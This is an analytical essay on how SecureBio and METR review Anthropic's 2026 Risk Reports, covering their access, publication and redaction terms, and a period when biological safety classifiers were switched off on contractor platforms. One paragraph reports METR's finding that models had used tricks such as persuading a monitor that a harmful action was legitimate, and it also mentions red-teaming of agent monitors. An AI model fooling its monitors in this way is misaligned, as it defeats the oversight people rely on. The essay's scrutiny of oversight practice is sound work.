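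The ratings are also imprecise. In August, Anthropic called the novel-weapons risk low even though its highest overall estimate was 400 times its lowest. Two biologists could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 and still both agree with the word "low", especially when "substantial uncertainty" follows it. SecureBio's agreement therefore means that specialists who had seen the redacted text did not think Anthropic should have used a more alarming word, but it doesn't support any particular number.

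SecureBio's review still has some value, because outside reviewers did not approve everything in the February report. METR found that the chapter on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. SecureBio's staff also know the subject well enough to catch errors that a general reader would miss, such as a mistaken claim about which laboratory step holds people back.

#### Reasons and thresholds

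春夏冬 describes METR's October review of the misalignment chapter as harsh. METR agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of the argument for that rating. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It did not think Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one. One of Anthropic's tests was supposed to show whether a model could hide its actions from the company's monitoring. METR objected that the test missed obvious tricks, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and that models had since used such tricks in real incidents.

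METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August chapter on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but doubted the company's position on its early warning threshold and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

For the pilot, 春夏冬 reports only that SecureBio agreed with the ratings, without giving its reasons or any view on the thresholds. The reasons matter because they determine how long the conclusion holds. If SecureBio thought the known-weapons risk was very low because Opus 4.6 wasn't much help to a beginner, its conclusion would hold even if the classifiers failed, but it couldn't be extended to a stronger model. If SecureBio instead relied on the classifiers, its conclusion might apply to stronger models, but only where the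 classifiers were running.

The thresholds matter because Anthropic reworded the one for novel weapons between the February report and the pilot's publication. If SecureBio had stated how Opus 4.6 fared under each wording, later reviewers would have had a baseline. That judgment would also have been easier to make than the same one about Mythos 5, since a weaker model is less likely to be near the threshold.

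Anthropic's policy calls for external reviewers to give disagreements and suggestions as well as a verdict. The disagreements and suggestions are usually the most useful parts to the company, which already knows its own rating. Suggestions can be specific. In October, METR recommended that Anthropic have people attack the monitoring system from end to end, and that it add to its list of risks the ways AI could corrupt the company's own decisions about safety. 春夏冬 gives no recommendations from SecureBio.

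### Whether the pilot could have found the classifier gap

The February report is an unusually good test of this kind of review because Anthropic later found a serious mistake in it. The report left out the contractor platforms where the classifiers were off, and 春夏冬's account of the pilot does not mention those platforms either.

An unredacted copy would not have helped. A reviewer can usually see where something has been redacted and ask for it, but has no such sign of information the company never wrote down. thezvi was pleased overall with what Anthropic disclosed in August, but only on the assumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. The February omission was apparently unintentional. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

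Follow-up questions had a better chance of finding the mistake, but they could still have missed it. If SecureBio had asked which traffic skipped the classifiers, someone at Anthropic might well have answered that only internal traffic and approved users did. That answer would have matched what Anthropic intended but not what was happening. To find the mistake, SecureBio would have had to ask for a list of everything that carried the internal-use flag, and someone would have had to get that list from the system.

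| Check | Would it have found the gap? |
|---|---|
| Reading the unredacted report | No, because Anthropic had left the platforms out |
| Asking which traffic skips the classifiers | Only if staff checked the system before answering |
| Looking for a drop in blocked conversations | No, because the count had never included the platforms |
| Sending a request that the classifiers should block from a contractor's account | Yes |

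The last check is also the easiest. It takes a few minutes and little knowledge of biology, because the tester can use any request that the classifiers are known to block. An outside reviewer would need an account on each platform, or could ask Anthropic to run the test and send the results. But someone still has to think of the platform first, and Anthropic had not. A reviewer could avoid this problem by starting from billing or computing records, which should show every large use of the models, including any that the safety staff have overlooked.

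Reviewers of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, wrote that they had to assume good faith for many of the company's claims. They warned that their methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. The classifier gap shows that good faith isn't enough, because Anthropic's staff could have answered every question honestly and still been wrong.

#### When Anthropic learned of the gap

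Constantin reports that the gap ended in April 2026. SecureBio published in July, after two months of questions and answers, so the classifiers were probably running on the platforms again for at least part of that time. It is unclear whether Anthropic had worked out what had happened by then.

If Anthropic had already discovered the gap in its classifier coverage, it should have told SecureBio before SecureBio endorsed a rating that depended on those classifiers. If it hadn't, SecureBio could have asked whether the classifiers were running everywhere, received a correct "yes", and still have missed the eleven months when they were not. SecureBio can settle this in its current review by asking Anthropic when it discovered the gap and who knew. The answer would show how far reviewers can rely on Anthropic to volunteer bad news, which matters more for future reviews than the gap itself.

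#### How wrong the rating was

Anthropic says the February rating for known weapons was one step too favourable. The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and notes that none of the ratings that worsened in August went above "low". Anthropic kept its rating for novel weapons, so SecureBio's agreement with that rating still matches the company's position.

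A one-step error would be a fairly good result for a first review of an incomplete document. However, the size of the error is again Anthropic's judgement, based on its search of old transcripts, in which a model did nearly all the reading. SecureBio now has the August chapters, in which Anthropic describes that search, and is better placed than anyone else outside the company to say whether one step is enough.

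### After the pilot

春夏冬 reports no change that Anthropic made because of the pilot. The company attributed its new known-weapons rating to the classifier gap. The August report described the company as of 15 July, so a review published that month came too late to shape much of it. The reviewers' questions might still have had some influence, because Anthropic was answering them while it was presumably preparing the report, and having to explain weak passages to a biologist might have helped it write better ones.

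The effect of METR's May review of the automated research chapter is easier to see. METR added an appendix to both the original and the updated version, explaining how it had carried out the review and how the two versions differed. It also promised to publish another update if changes in Anthropic's final text materially affected its opinions. Readers could compare METR's view before and after the revisions. SecureBio could adopt this format with little effort, and it would suit biology well, because a reviewer can often say that a company has fixed a problem without describing the problem.

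The August correction also left the July review out of date. Someone who finds the review on its own will read that biosecurity specialists agreed with a rating that Anthropic has since withdrawn. SecureBio promises to publish errata to its model assessments when it discovers errors or changes its opinion. That promise does not formally cover reviews of a company's risk report, but the reason for it applies just as well. SecureBio could add a note saying that Anthropic has changed the rating, and whether SecureBio would have agreed with the old one had it known about the platforms. It would not need to admit a mistake.

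SecureBio was still working on the August chapters on 23 October, when 春夏冬's article appeared, and no review of them has turned up since. METR has finished its reviews of the August chapters on misalignment and automated research. For the automated research review, it had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, as part of its wider assessment of how AI is accelerating Anthropic's research.

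The pilot came out about five months after the February report. At the same pace, SecureBio would publish its next review around the middle of January 2027, a month before Anthropic's next Risk Report is due. SecureBio may be quicker this time because it has already worked out the procedure and knows how Anthropic argues. But it also has more to examine, including stronger models, a revised threshold and the search of the contractors' transcripts.

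## What SecureBio and METR are allowed to see

An outside evaluator's access consists of the documents it can read, the systems it can use, the people it can question and the models it can run. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information, which can make their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way of describing the access an evaluator gets.

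It also matters who chooses the material. If a company gives a reviewer 110 pages about a safeguard, the reviewer can judge whether those pages support the company's claims. The reviewer can also look for pages that contradict those claims if it can pick any 110 pages from the company's files.

### Anthropic's three access levels

In its October post, Anthropic sorted evaluators into three levels, each with its own mix of information and publication rights. 春夏冬 sets out the information side as follows:

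| Level | What the evaluator can see |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrowly defined investigation needs, as chosen by Anthropic |
| 2 | More than at level 1 |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see, including how models are trained and how safeguards operate |

The description of level 2 is vague about what information the evaluator can see. The clearer difference from level 1 is that the evaluator can publish without Anthropic's approval. METR is the only evaluator at level 3 so far, although Anthropic says it would like to have several there eventually.

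Suppose Anthropic asked a level 1 evaluator whether a classifier blocks 50 dangerous questions. Anthropic would supply the questions, a way to submit them and perhaps its own results. It would have no reason to supply a list of places where the classifier was switched off, because the evaluator wasn't asked about that. A level 3 evaluator could come across that list while looking for something else.

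Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains more fully what this kind of access is for. Embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. This should let them check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and "identify blind spots". A level 1 evaluator would have difficulty finding blind spots, since Anthropic cannot select documents about a problem it hasn't noticed.

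### METR's position inside Anthropic

On paper, the six people from METR have what level 3 provides: company hardware, a workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

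That encouragement may be as useful as the hardware, because much of what people know about a large system isn't written down. An engineer may mention over lunch, for example, that a setting has never worked properly. But encouragement is weaker than an obligation, so an employee who is busy, or who would be embarrassed by the answer, can presumably put off a question from METR as easily as one from a colleague.

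The comparison with Anthropic's risk teams also sets an upper limit on METR's access. A risk team doesn't necessarily see everything that the security, legal or infrastructure teams see. If Anthropic's risk staff lack a record, METR's staff may well lack it too.

#### What Anthropic withholds

Anthropic says it withholds only a few predefined categories of information, such as customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, and the architecture (internal design) of its models. Sizov lists the same three examples as grounds on which Anthropic can require redactions, so they may limit both what METR sees and what it publishes.

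春夏冬 summarises a note in which Anthropic explains its decision on architecture. Evaluators also work with other companies and could accidentally reveal what they have seen. Leaked architecture details would be especially damaging, and they usually have little to do with assessing risk. If they turn out to be highly relevant, Anthropic can share them after explicit internal approval.

This seems right for most questions about biological weapons. Someone judging whether a model can help grow a virus needs to see its answers and would learn almost nothing from the number of layers in its network. Architecture is more likely to matter for misalignment, for example if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. METR would then depend on Anthropic agreeing that the information was relevant.

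Excluding customer data would be a bigger problem for biology. Most people who tried to use Claude to make a biological weapon would do it through an ordinary account, so the best evidence would be in customers' conversations. Anthropic has good reasons to protect those conversations, and it can give an evaluator counts or anonymised extracts instead. But an embedded biosecurity team working under METR's exclusions might have trouble studying the misuse it was there to assess.

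Legal privilege could also cover more than it appears to, because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, and some of the most careful analysis may then be privileged. METR could still interview the engineers and examine the systems, but might not get to read the company's own account of what went wrong.

#### The separation from the rest of METR

Anthropic gives access only to a small team working under an enforceable contract. The rest of METR, including researchers working with Anthropic on other projects, has no access to that team's work. Anthropic says the arrangement is not a way for other organisations to get information about the company or its customers.

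METR was already used to handling secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a closed group within the organisation may know. In August, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The incidents sound minor, but they show why Anthropic might worry about leaks from a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several AI companies.

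The separation prevents the team's six members from freely asking their colleagues for help. If they find something odd in an area that another METR researcher knows well, they can't simply show that researcher the evidence. In September, before Anthropic published these terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff to be a serious check on the company. Six people can investigate a few subjects thoroughly, but they cannot watch a whole frontier AI developer, and they would have to divide their time between biology and the subjects METR knows best.

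#### How long the access lasts

Anthropic's chief executive promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in September, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. 春夏冬 mentions no minimum term. "Ongoing" is therefore safer than "permanent", although Anthropic would considerably damage its reputation if it removed METR's team after an unfavourable finding.

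Even so, continuous access is better than a visit, because an evaluator who stays can see whether a company fixes a fault and whether it does so before the next model arrives.

### SecureBio's current access

Anthropic says its partners other than METR are at an early stage, with less information and narrower publication rights, so SecureBio is not at level 3. The known terms of its work fit level 1 best, but this is an inference, since neither organisation has announced a level for SecureBio.

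The inference is based on the pilot review, for which SecureBio received the unredacted report and other documents that Anthropic supplied. That review covered only the chemical and biological chapters. Anthropic could also block its publication, whereas a level 2 evaluator can publish without approval. The current review may have better terms, but that would be a little surprising. SecureBio was already working on it when Anthropic announced the levels, and METR's October review of another chapter of the same Risk Report still used the older terms.

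Level 1 can still involve a lot of material. For its review of the February chapter on automated research, METR saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. SecureBio asked more than 70 questions about the February chapters it reviewed. So until this autumn, SecureBio's access to written material was roughly comparable to METR's for a similar review.

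METR's access increased gradually. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR reached level 3 almost exactly a year after its first published review. If SecureBio's access increased at the same pace after its July pilot, it would have a team inside Anthropic in the summer of 2027, but Anthropic has promised only to consider a wider engagement after the current review.

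#### What remains undisclosed

Anthropic has not disclosed whether SecureBio can interview Anthropic's staff, read its safeguard logs or use its models with the safeguards removed. Each kind of access would help with a different part of the review.

Interviews would be the easiest to arrange, since METR's 2025 review shows that an evaluator can speak to employees without having a desk at Anthropic. They would be especially useful for the Novel-weapons threat, where Anthropic relies heavily on the impressions of a few experts. A biologist at SecureBio could ask one of those experts which of the model's suggestions had seemed naive, and why. A written summary would probably omit or understate the doubts and disagreements that make such a conversation informative.

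Logs would let SecureBio check a risk report's claims about the blocking classifiers, such as what kind of traffic each one is supposed to monitor. The logs show how many conversations a classifier actually examined, how many it stopped and what happened next.

Access to models without safeguards would help SecureBio test the models' abilities in biology. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a study in which RAND researchers gave biological tasks to several models. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, which made their abilities hard to judge, and the researchers did not try to get around the refusals. Anyone who tests the public version of a Claude model has the same difficulty, because a low score could result from either a lack of ability or the safeguards.

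Anthropic dealt with this problem in its own trials, which it describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic wrote that, in limited cases like this, trusted parties need the model without safeguards to measure the most it can do. Few parties, if any, seem to have a better claim to that trust than SecureBio.

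Only Anthropic's staff use Model 2, the strongest model in the August report, so SecureBio cannot run even a version with safeguards unless Anthropic arranges it. Otherwise, SecureBio has to judge the model entirely from what Anthropic tells it.

#### An intermediate arrangement

Anthropic could give SecureBio much more access without giving it the same role as METR. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and is giving each the access its assessment needs. Depending on the work, this can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run to date as the subject of one of METR's assessments, but METR will set its own priorities within that run.

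Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. That criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the same arrangement would still give SecureBio much more access than it has now. Anthropic could, for instance, limit the review to its biological safeguards and let SecureBio decide which records to examine. This would avoid exposing unrelated commercial secrets, and Anthropic would no longer choose the evidence about itself.

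### The two roles side by side

| | SecureBio | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The chemical and biological weapons chapters of the August Risk Report | Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and how its safeguards work in practice |
| Material | In the pilot, the unredacted report, extra documents and answers to questions. The current terms are undisclosed | Internal tools, systems and staff, apart from the excluded categories |
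| Place of work | No workspace at Anthropic announced | Anthropic's premises |
| Duration | Until the review is finished | Ongoing |
| Who chooses the evidence | Mostly Anthropic, judging by the pilot, though SecureBio can ask for more | Mostly METR, within the exclusions |

The last row is the least clear-cut. Anthropic did not fully control what SecureBio saw in the pilot, because SecureBio's questions influenced it. METR's team cannot examine everything, so it will often start from what Anthropic's staff suggest is important.

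### Could either of them tell whether a safeguard was running?

On 10 March 2026, during the eleven-month gap, the biological classifiers were not running on the platforms where contractors talk with Claude. Suppose that Anthropic had not yet noticed, and an evaluator wanted to know whether the classifiers had been running that day.

Under the pilot's terms, SecureBio would have to ask for information. The best request would be for the number of exchanges on each platform on 10 March and the number that the classifiers examined. If the classifiers were running properly, these should match. Constantin reported that the contractor platforms handled about 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or roughly 400,000 a day. The correct answer for those platforms would therefore have been about 400,000 exchanges, with none examined, and the problem would have been clear without any expertise in biology.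 But the request would reveal this only if Anthropic's staff included the contractor platforms, which they had overlooked.

METR's team could try to collect the numbers itself. It could look up how Anthropic had configured the classifiers on 10 March, compare the classifiers' records with the total traffic, and ask an engineer about any difference. The classifiers' logs alone would not be enough, because the flag that switched off blocking had also switched off logging. But someone who had both records would find it suspicious that a platform with hundreds of thousands of exchanges had an empty log. The contractors were not customers, so the exclusion of customer data might not prevent METR from seeing their traffic.

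All this assumes that METR's tools reach those records, which is likely but not certain, and that someone thinks to look. Anthropic's own risk staff presumably had at least as much access as METR has now, and they missed the gap for eleven months. METR's exercise on the monitoring of AI agents, published on 26 March, took place while the gap was open. It found weaknesses in the systems it was testing, which did not include the biological classifiers. An embedded team has a better chance of finding a fault like this one, but only if it spends some time on systems nobody has complained about.

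Anthropic's current practices are easier to check than its past ones. METR's team could send a test request every morning through each internal route it can use, but SecureBio can reach only Anthropic's public products.

SecureBio would be better placed to judge how well the classifiers work. A classifier can be on all day and still let through a cleverly worded question about making a virus more transmissible. Testing for this requires specialists who can tell dangerous questions from ones that only sound dangerous. The obvious solution is for SecureBio to write the test questions and for METR to send them from inside Anthropic. Anthropic would have to permit this, since its contract separates METR's team even from other people at METR, but SecureBio would only need to share the questions, and METR would only need to report how many were blocked.

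### Expertise and repeatable tests

Irene Solaiman has warned that reviewers need suitable expertise and comparable methods as well as access, and her warning applies to both organisations. METR has excellent access, but its expertise lies outside biology. Its published work on Anthropic covers sabotage, automated research, misalignment and the monitoring of agents, but not biological weapons. Someone from METR might not be able to tell from a transcript whether Claude's advice on a laboratory procedure would work. SecureBio's staff probably could, but nothing disclosed so far shows that they have had access to such transcripts.

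Qualified reviewers with the right access can still be unsure. In its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a subject it knows very well, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Biological evidence is unlikely to be any clearer, because nobody can test the most important claim, that a team with the model could make a new weapon, by letting a team try.

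Both organisations have repeatable tests in their own fields. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, and has done this for successive Claude models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test also stayed the same from one Claude model to the next, so their scores could be compared. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below world-class experts on the test to scoring comfortably above them.

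A review of a risk report is much harder to repeat. Other biologists might disagree with SecureBio if they read the same private material, but they can't get it. SecureBio could make its reviews more comparable by asking Anthropic a fixed set of core questions about every Risk Report and recording how the answers change. It would still need new questions for new problems, but the fixed set would make it easier to notice when a once-precise answer has become vague.

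According to EconoTimes, Solaiman also pointed out that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. METR probably cannot take away a copy of the weights, since they reveal a good deal about architecture, which Anthropic withholds. An outsider who wants to repeat METR's tests on an unreleased Claude model will therefore need Anthropic's cooperation, however carefully METR describes its methods.

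Her last point was about AI agents, which consist of a model and the software around it, known as a harness. A better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the difference. This matters for biology because a model that gives mediocre answers in conversation might do far better with protein design software and several attempts at each step. SecureBio has built tests for this. If Anthropic shares only the results of its own tests, SecureBio should at least ask which tools the model had, how long it ran, and whether anyone tried to improve the harness.

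## What SecureBio and METR are allowed to publish

SecureBio and METR cannot order Anthropic to fix anything, so most of their influence comes from what they publish. A company can limit what an evaluator publishes in four ways.

Suppose SecureBio finishes a review of the August chapters and sends Anthropic the draft. If Anthropic has a right of approval, SecureBio can't publish until the company says yes, so Anthropic can hold up the review just by not replying. If Anthropic has a veto, SecureBio can publish unless the company says no, which someone at Anthropic has to decide and may have to defend. If Anthropic has only a right of redaction, SecureBio can publish the review but must leave out certain information. The contract may list the categories that Anthropic can remove, such as trade secrets, but whoever decides whether a particular sentence falls into one of them still has some power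 over what is published.

If Anthropic makes the final decision about what counts as a trade secret, it can remove findings that SecureBio considers important. For example, SecureBio might report that a blocking classifier missed 6 of 50 dangerous questions, and consider that number the main finding of the review. Anthropic might call the number a trade secret because competitors could learn from it how well the classifier works.

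A right to redact that isn't limited to specific categories of information is nearly as strong as a veto, because the company could remove the conclusions. But SecureBio could then publish the heavily redacted review, which would probably attract more attention than publishing nothing.

### Anthropic's powers at each access level

春夏冬 gives the publication terms for Anthropic's three access levels, for SecureBio's pilot and for METR's October review. METR gives the terms of its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

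| Arrangement | Can Anthropic stop publication? | What can Anthropic redact? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yes, because the evaluator needs its approval | Not stated, but it can withhold approval until the evaluator changes the text |
| Level 2 | No | Information in set categories |
| Level 3 (METR's embedded team) | No | The same as at level 2 |
| SecureBio's pilot, July 2026 | Yes, by veto | It had a right to redact, but the limits are undisclosed |
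| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | Yes, by veto | Any part |
| METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 | METR mentions no such right | Any non-public information |

Moving up from level 2 to level 3 lets an evaluator see more, but its publication rights stay the same.

At level 3, for example, Anthropic can require METR to remove text that reproduces confidential intellectual property. Anthropic makes the final decision about what falls into each category. In response, METR can publicly state what access and information it received, and evaluators at levels 2 and 3 can publish their opinion on whether a redaction was justified. These rights matter because, as 春夏冬 points out, outsiders could learn that Anthropic had removed a conclusion only from the evaluator's own statement.

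Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, a broader right than the one it had announced for level 3 three weeks earlier. METR's staff had been working on the assessment for months, so the two organisations probably agreed its terms before Anthropic announced the levels. If so, METR has not yet published a major piece of work under the level 3 terms, and nobody knows how Anthropic will interpret the categories.

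Neither organisation has disclosed the publication terms of SecureBio's current review. The known terms of its work best fit level 1, so Anthropic can probably still stop publication, as it could with the pilot. SecureBio could clarify this by stating its terms at the top of the review, as METR did in October.

### How Anthropic has used its powers over METR

METR lists five external reviews of Anthropic's risk documents that it published between October 2025 and November 2026. It therefore has a much longer record than SecureBio of publishing about Anthropic, including unwelcome findings.

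#### The May review

METR's May review was the most critical of Anthropic's reasoning. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

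METR also found that Anthropic had counted one person's unanswered question as a "no". This is a small mistake, but it matters more in a small survey, and a reader of the public report could not have found it. The same kind of mistake would be serious in biology. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. If one had said nothing about the model's most dangerous ability, and Anthropic had counted that as a sign that the ability was unimpressive, a third of the evidence would have been wrong.

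METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR published both conclusions and advised readers to use its original review rather than the version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. This was good practice because a company can fix a weak passage after a reviewer complains, and people who read only the corrected version would not know how weak the original was.

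#### The October review and the unused veto

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it, but according to 春夏冬, it did neither. After discussions with the company, METR made minor wording changes and improved its experimental method, but did not change its conclusions. It still attributed little of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, and it evidently doesn't veto every criticism. But METR had agreed with the company's overall rating. Nobody has seen what Anthropic would do with a veto if a reviewer concluded that a risk was high and that the company should withdraw a model. Anthropic would be most tempted to use the veto in that case, and using it would do the most harm.

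A veto can also affect a review even if Anthropic never uses it. A reviewer who knows that a harsh sentence could keep six months' work from being published may soften it before the company sees the draft. There is no evidence that METR or SecureBio did this, but it would leave no trace. METR has been open about a milder form of the problem. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced how it designed the exercise. One result was a "silent exit" option, which presumably let a company drop out without METR announcing it.

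METR had more control over publication in that exercise than SecureBio had in its pilot. METR sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish, and made clear that this was notice, not a request for approval. It then made small edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This shows that a company can check a report for mistakes without being able to block its publication.

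#### The November redactions

In its 5 November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

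METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions in either the table or the text. Its review of the August chapter on automated research, published the same day under the same redaction terms, also describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

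Even so, readers had to guess what the redacted evidence showed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying a stronger case for rapid acceleration than it was allowed to publish. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader could reasonably expect the full report to be less conclusive than Mowshowitz did. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the existing ones were worth accepting if METR could not have published without them. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

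Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

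The reply was candid, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for inviting evaluators. In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. In November, the public and members of parliament got METR's conclusions without the best evidence. This is an improvement on having to trust Anthropic, since METR has less reason to play down the risk, but people still have to take METR's conclusions on trust.

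Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that that isn't enough, because the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). An accountant's signature is useful partly because other accountants know what checks it represents. But Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence to judge the evaluator's method. Biology has a similar problem, because nobody yet knows how to convert a model's test scores into a probability of catastrophe.

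### Why redactions are harder to judge in biology

Anthropic chose to protect its commercial secrets in November, and people can argue about whether it protected too much. But SecureBio would have to withhold some evidence about biological risk even if Anthropic wanted to publish everything. A question that gets past the classifiers is direct evidence of a weakness in them, but it is also an information hazard because anyone could copy it. If the question were redacted from SecureBio's review, readers could not tell whether it was removed because it was dangerous, embarrassing, or both.

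Anthropic has previously grouped different reasons for redaction together. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological and similar weapons met its own standard. A notice at the front lists three kinds of content that the internal version covers in more detail: proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. Withholding the first protects Anthropic's business, and withholding the second protects the public. Withholding the third may only protect the company from criticism of unfinished work, although an early analysis can also mislead readers. A reader who knows only that all three reasons apply somewhere in the document cannot tell which one explains a particular gap.

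When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it gave training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of details it would redact. Neither example has much to do with the danger of publishing weapons information. It would help if Anthropic labelled each redaction with its reason, even just "hazard" or "commercial". SecureBio could then check the labels against the unredacted text and report how many it agreed with.

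In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the original text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. But it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the February chapter on automated research, although the company relied substantially on such evidence. SecureBio would need to make this check part of its review, since even an experienced reviewer doesn't always do it.

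SecureBio could often publish a finding without the dangerous details:

| Evidence | Why it is dangerous | What SecureBio could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that got past a classifier | Others could copy the wording | How many got past, and how many SecureBio or Anthropic tried |
| A conversation in which Claude gives expert advice | Someone could follow the advice | How specialists rated it, and whether it changed SecureBio's view of the risk |
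| A weakness in how Anthropic vets people it exempts from the classifiers | An impostor could use it | That there was a weakness, and whether Anthropic has fixed it |

SecureBio can't always describe its findings safely. If it published that a model was unusually good at one particular laboratory step, someone planning a weapon would learn when to use the model. METR had a similar but less serious problem in November, when it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. SecureBio may sometimes have to say only that it has seen something worrying, which readers will find frustrating and Anthropic may find unfair.

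SecureBio is better placed than Anthropic to decide what is too dangerous to publish. Its published practice is to consult the BioTIER refusal set, apparently a collection of requests that AI models should refuse, or representatives of universities, civil society and governments. It can also do both. Anthropic also has people who understand these hazards, but it has a commercial interest in the decision.

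A right to redact already deals with dangerous details in a biology review. Anthropic could argue that it also needs a veto as a last protection against a dangerous publication. A veto would add protection only if the whole review were dangerous, including its overall conclusion, and it is hard to see how a conclusion like "we think the risk is medium" could help anyone make a weapon.

### Whether readers could detect a misleading omission

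The usual remedy is for the evaluator to state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR was doing this before its recent work with Anthropic. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted detail about a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not check that, but they knew what sort of material was missing.

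Suppose SecureBio reads the records of 12 sessions in which experts worked with a Claude model. In ten, the experts found its advice unoriginal. In the other two, the model solved a problem they had failed to solve. Anthropic redacts the account of those two sessions as an information hazard, and SecureBio agrees that the details are dangerous. The published review then accurately states that experts in most sessions were unimpressed, but a reader would naturally think the model was weak.

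If the two sessions were removed without a mark, readers could not detect the omission. A black bar would reveal it, but not whether the missing material was good or bad news. If SecureBio added that the redactions materially affected its conclusions, readers would know to be careful. The best protection would be a count, such as a statement that SecureBio had read 12 sessions and could describe only ten, because readers would then know how much was missing. SecureBio could also say that the other two had made it more worried, and neither statement would help anyone make a weapon.

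The direction is important because a standard statement that the redactions did not affect SecureBio's conclusion can be true and still mislead. Anthropic's "low" rating covers such a wide range of probabilities that the two missing sessions could raise SecureBio's estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 without changing the rating.

Evaluators also have to decide which redactions are important enough to mention. In its report on four companies, METR used a "qualified" statement for redactions that were relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been redacted without a qualified statement or a note in the text. Even if METR's judgement was right every time, readers who saw neither could not conclude that nothing of interest was missing.

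#### The missing factor of two

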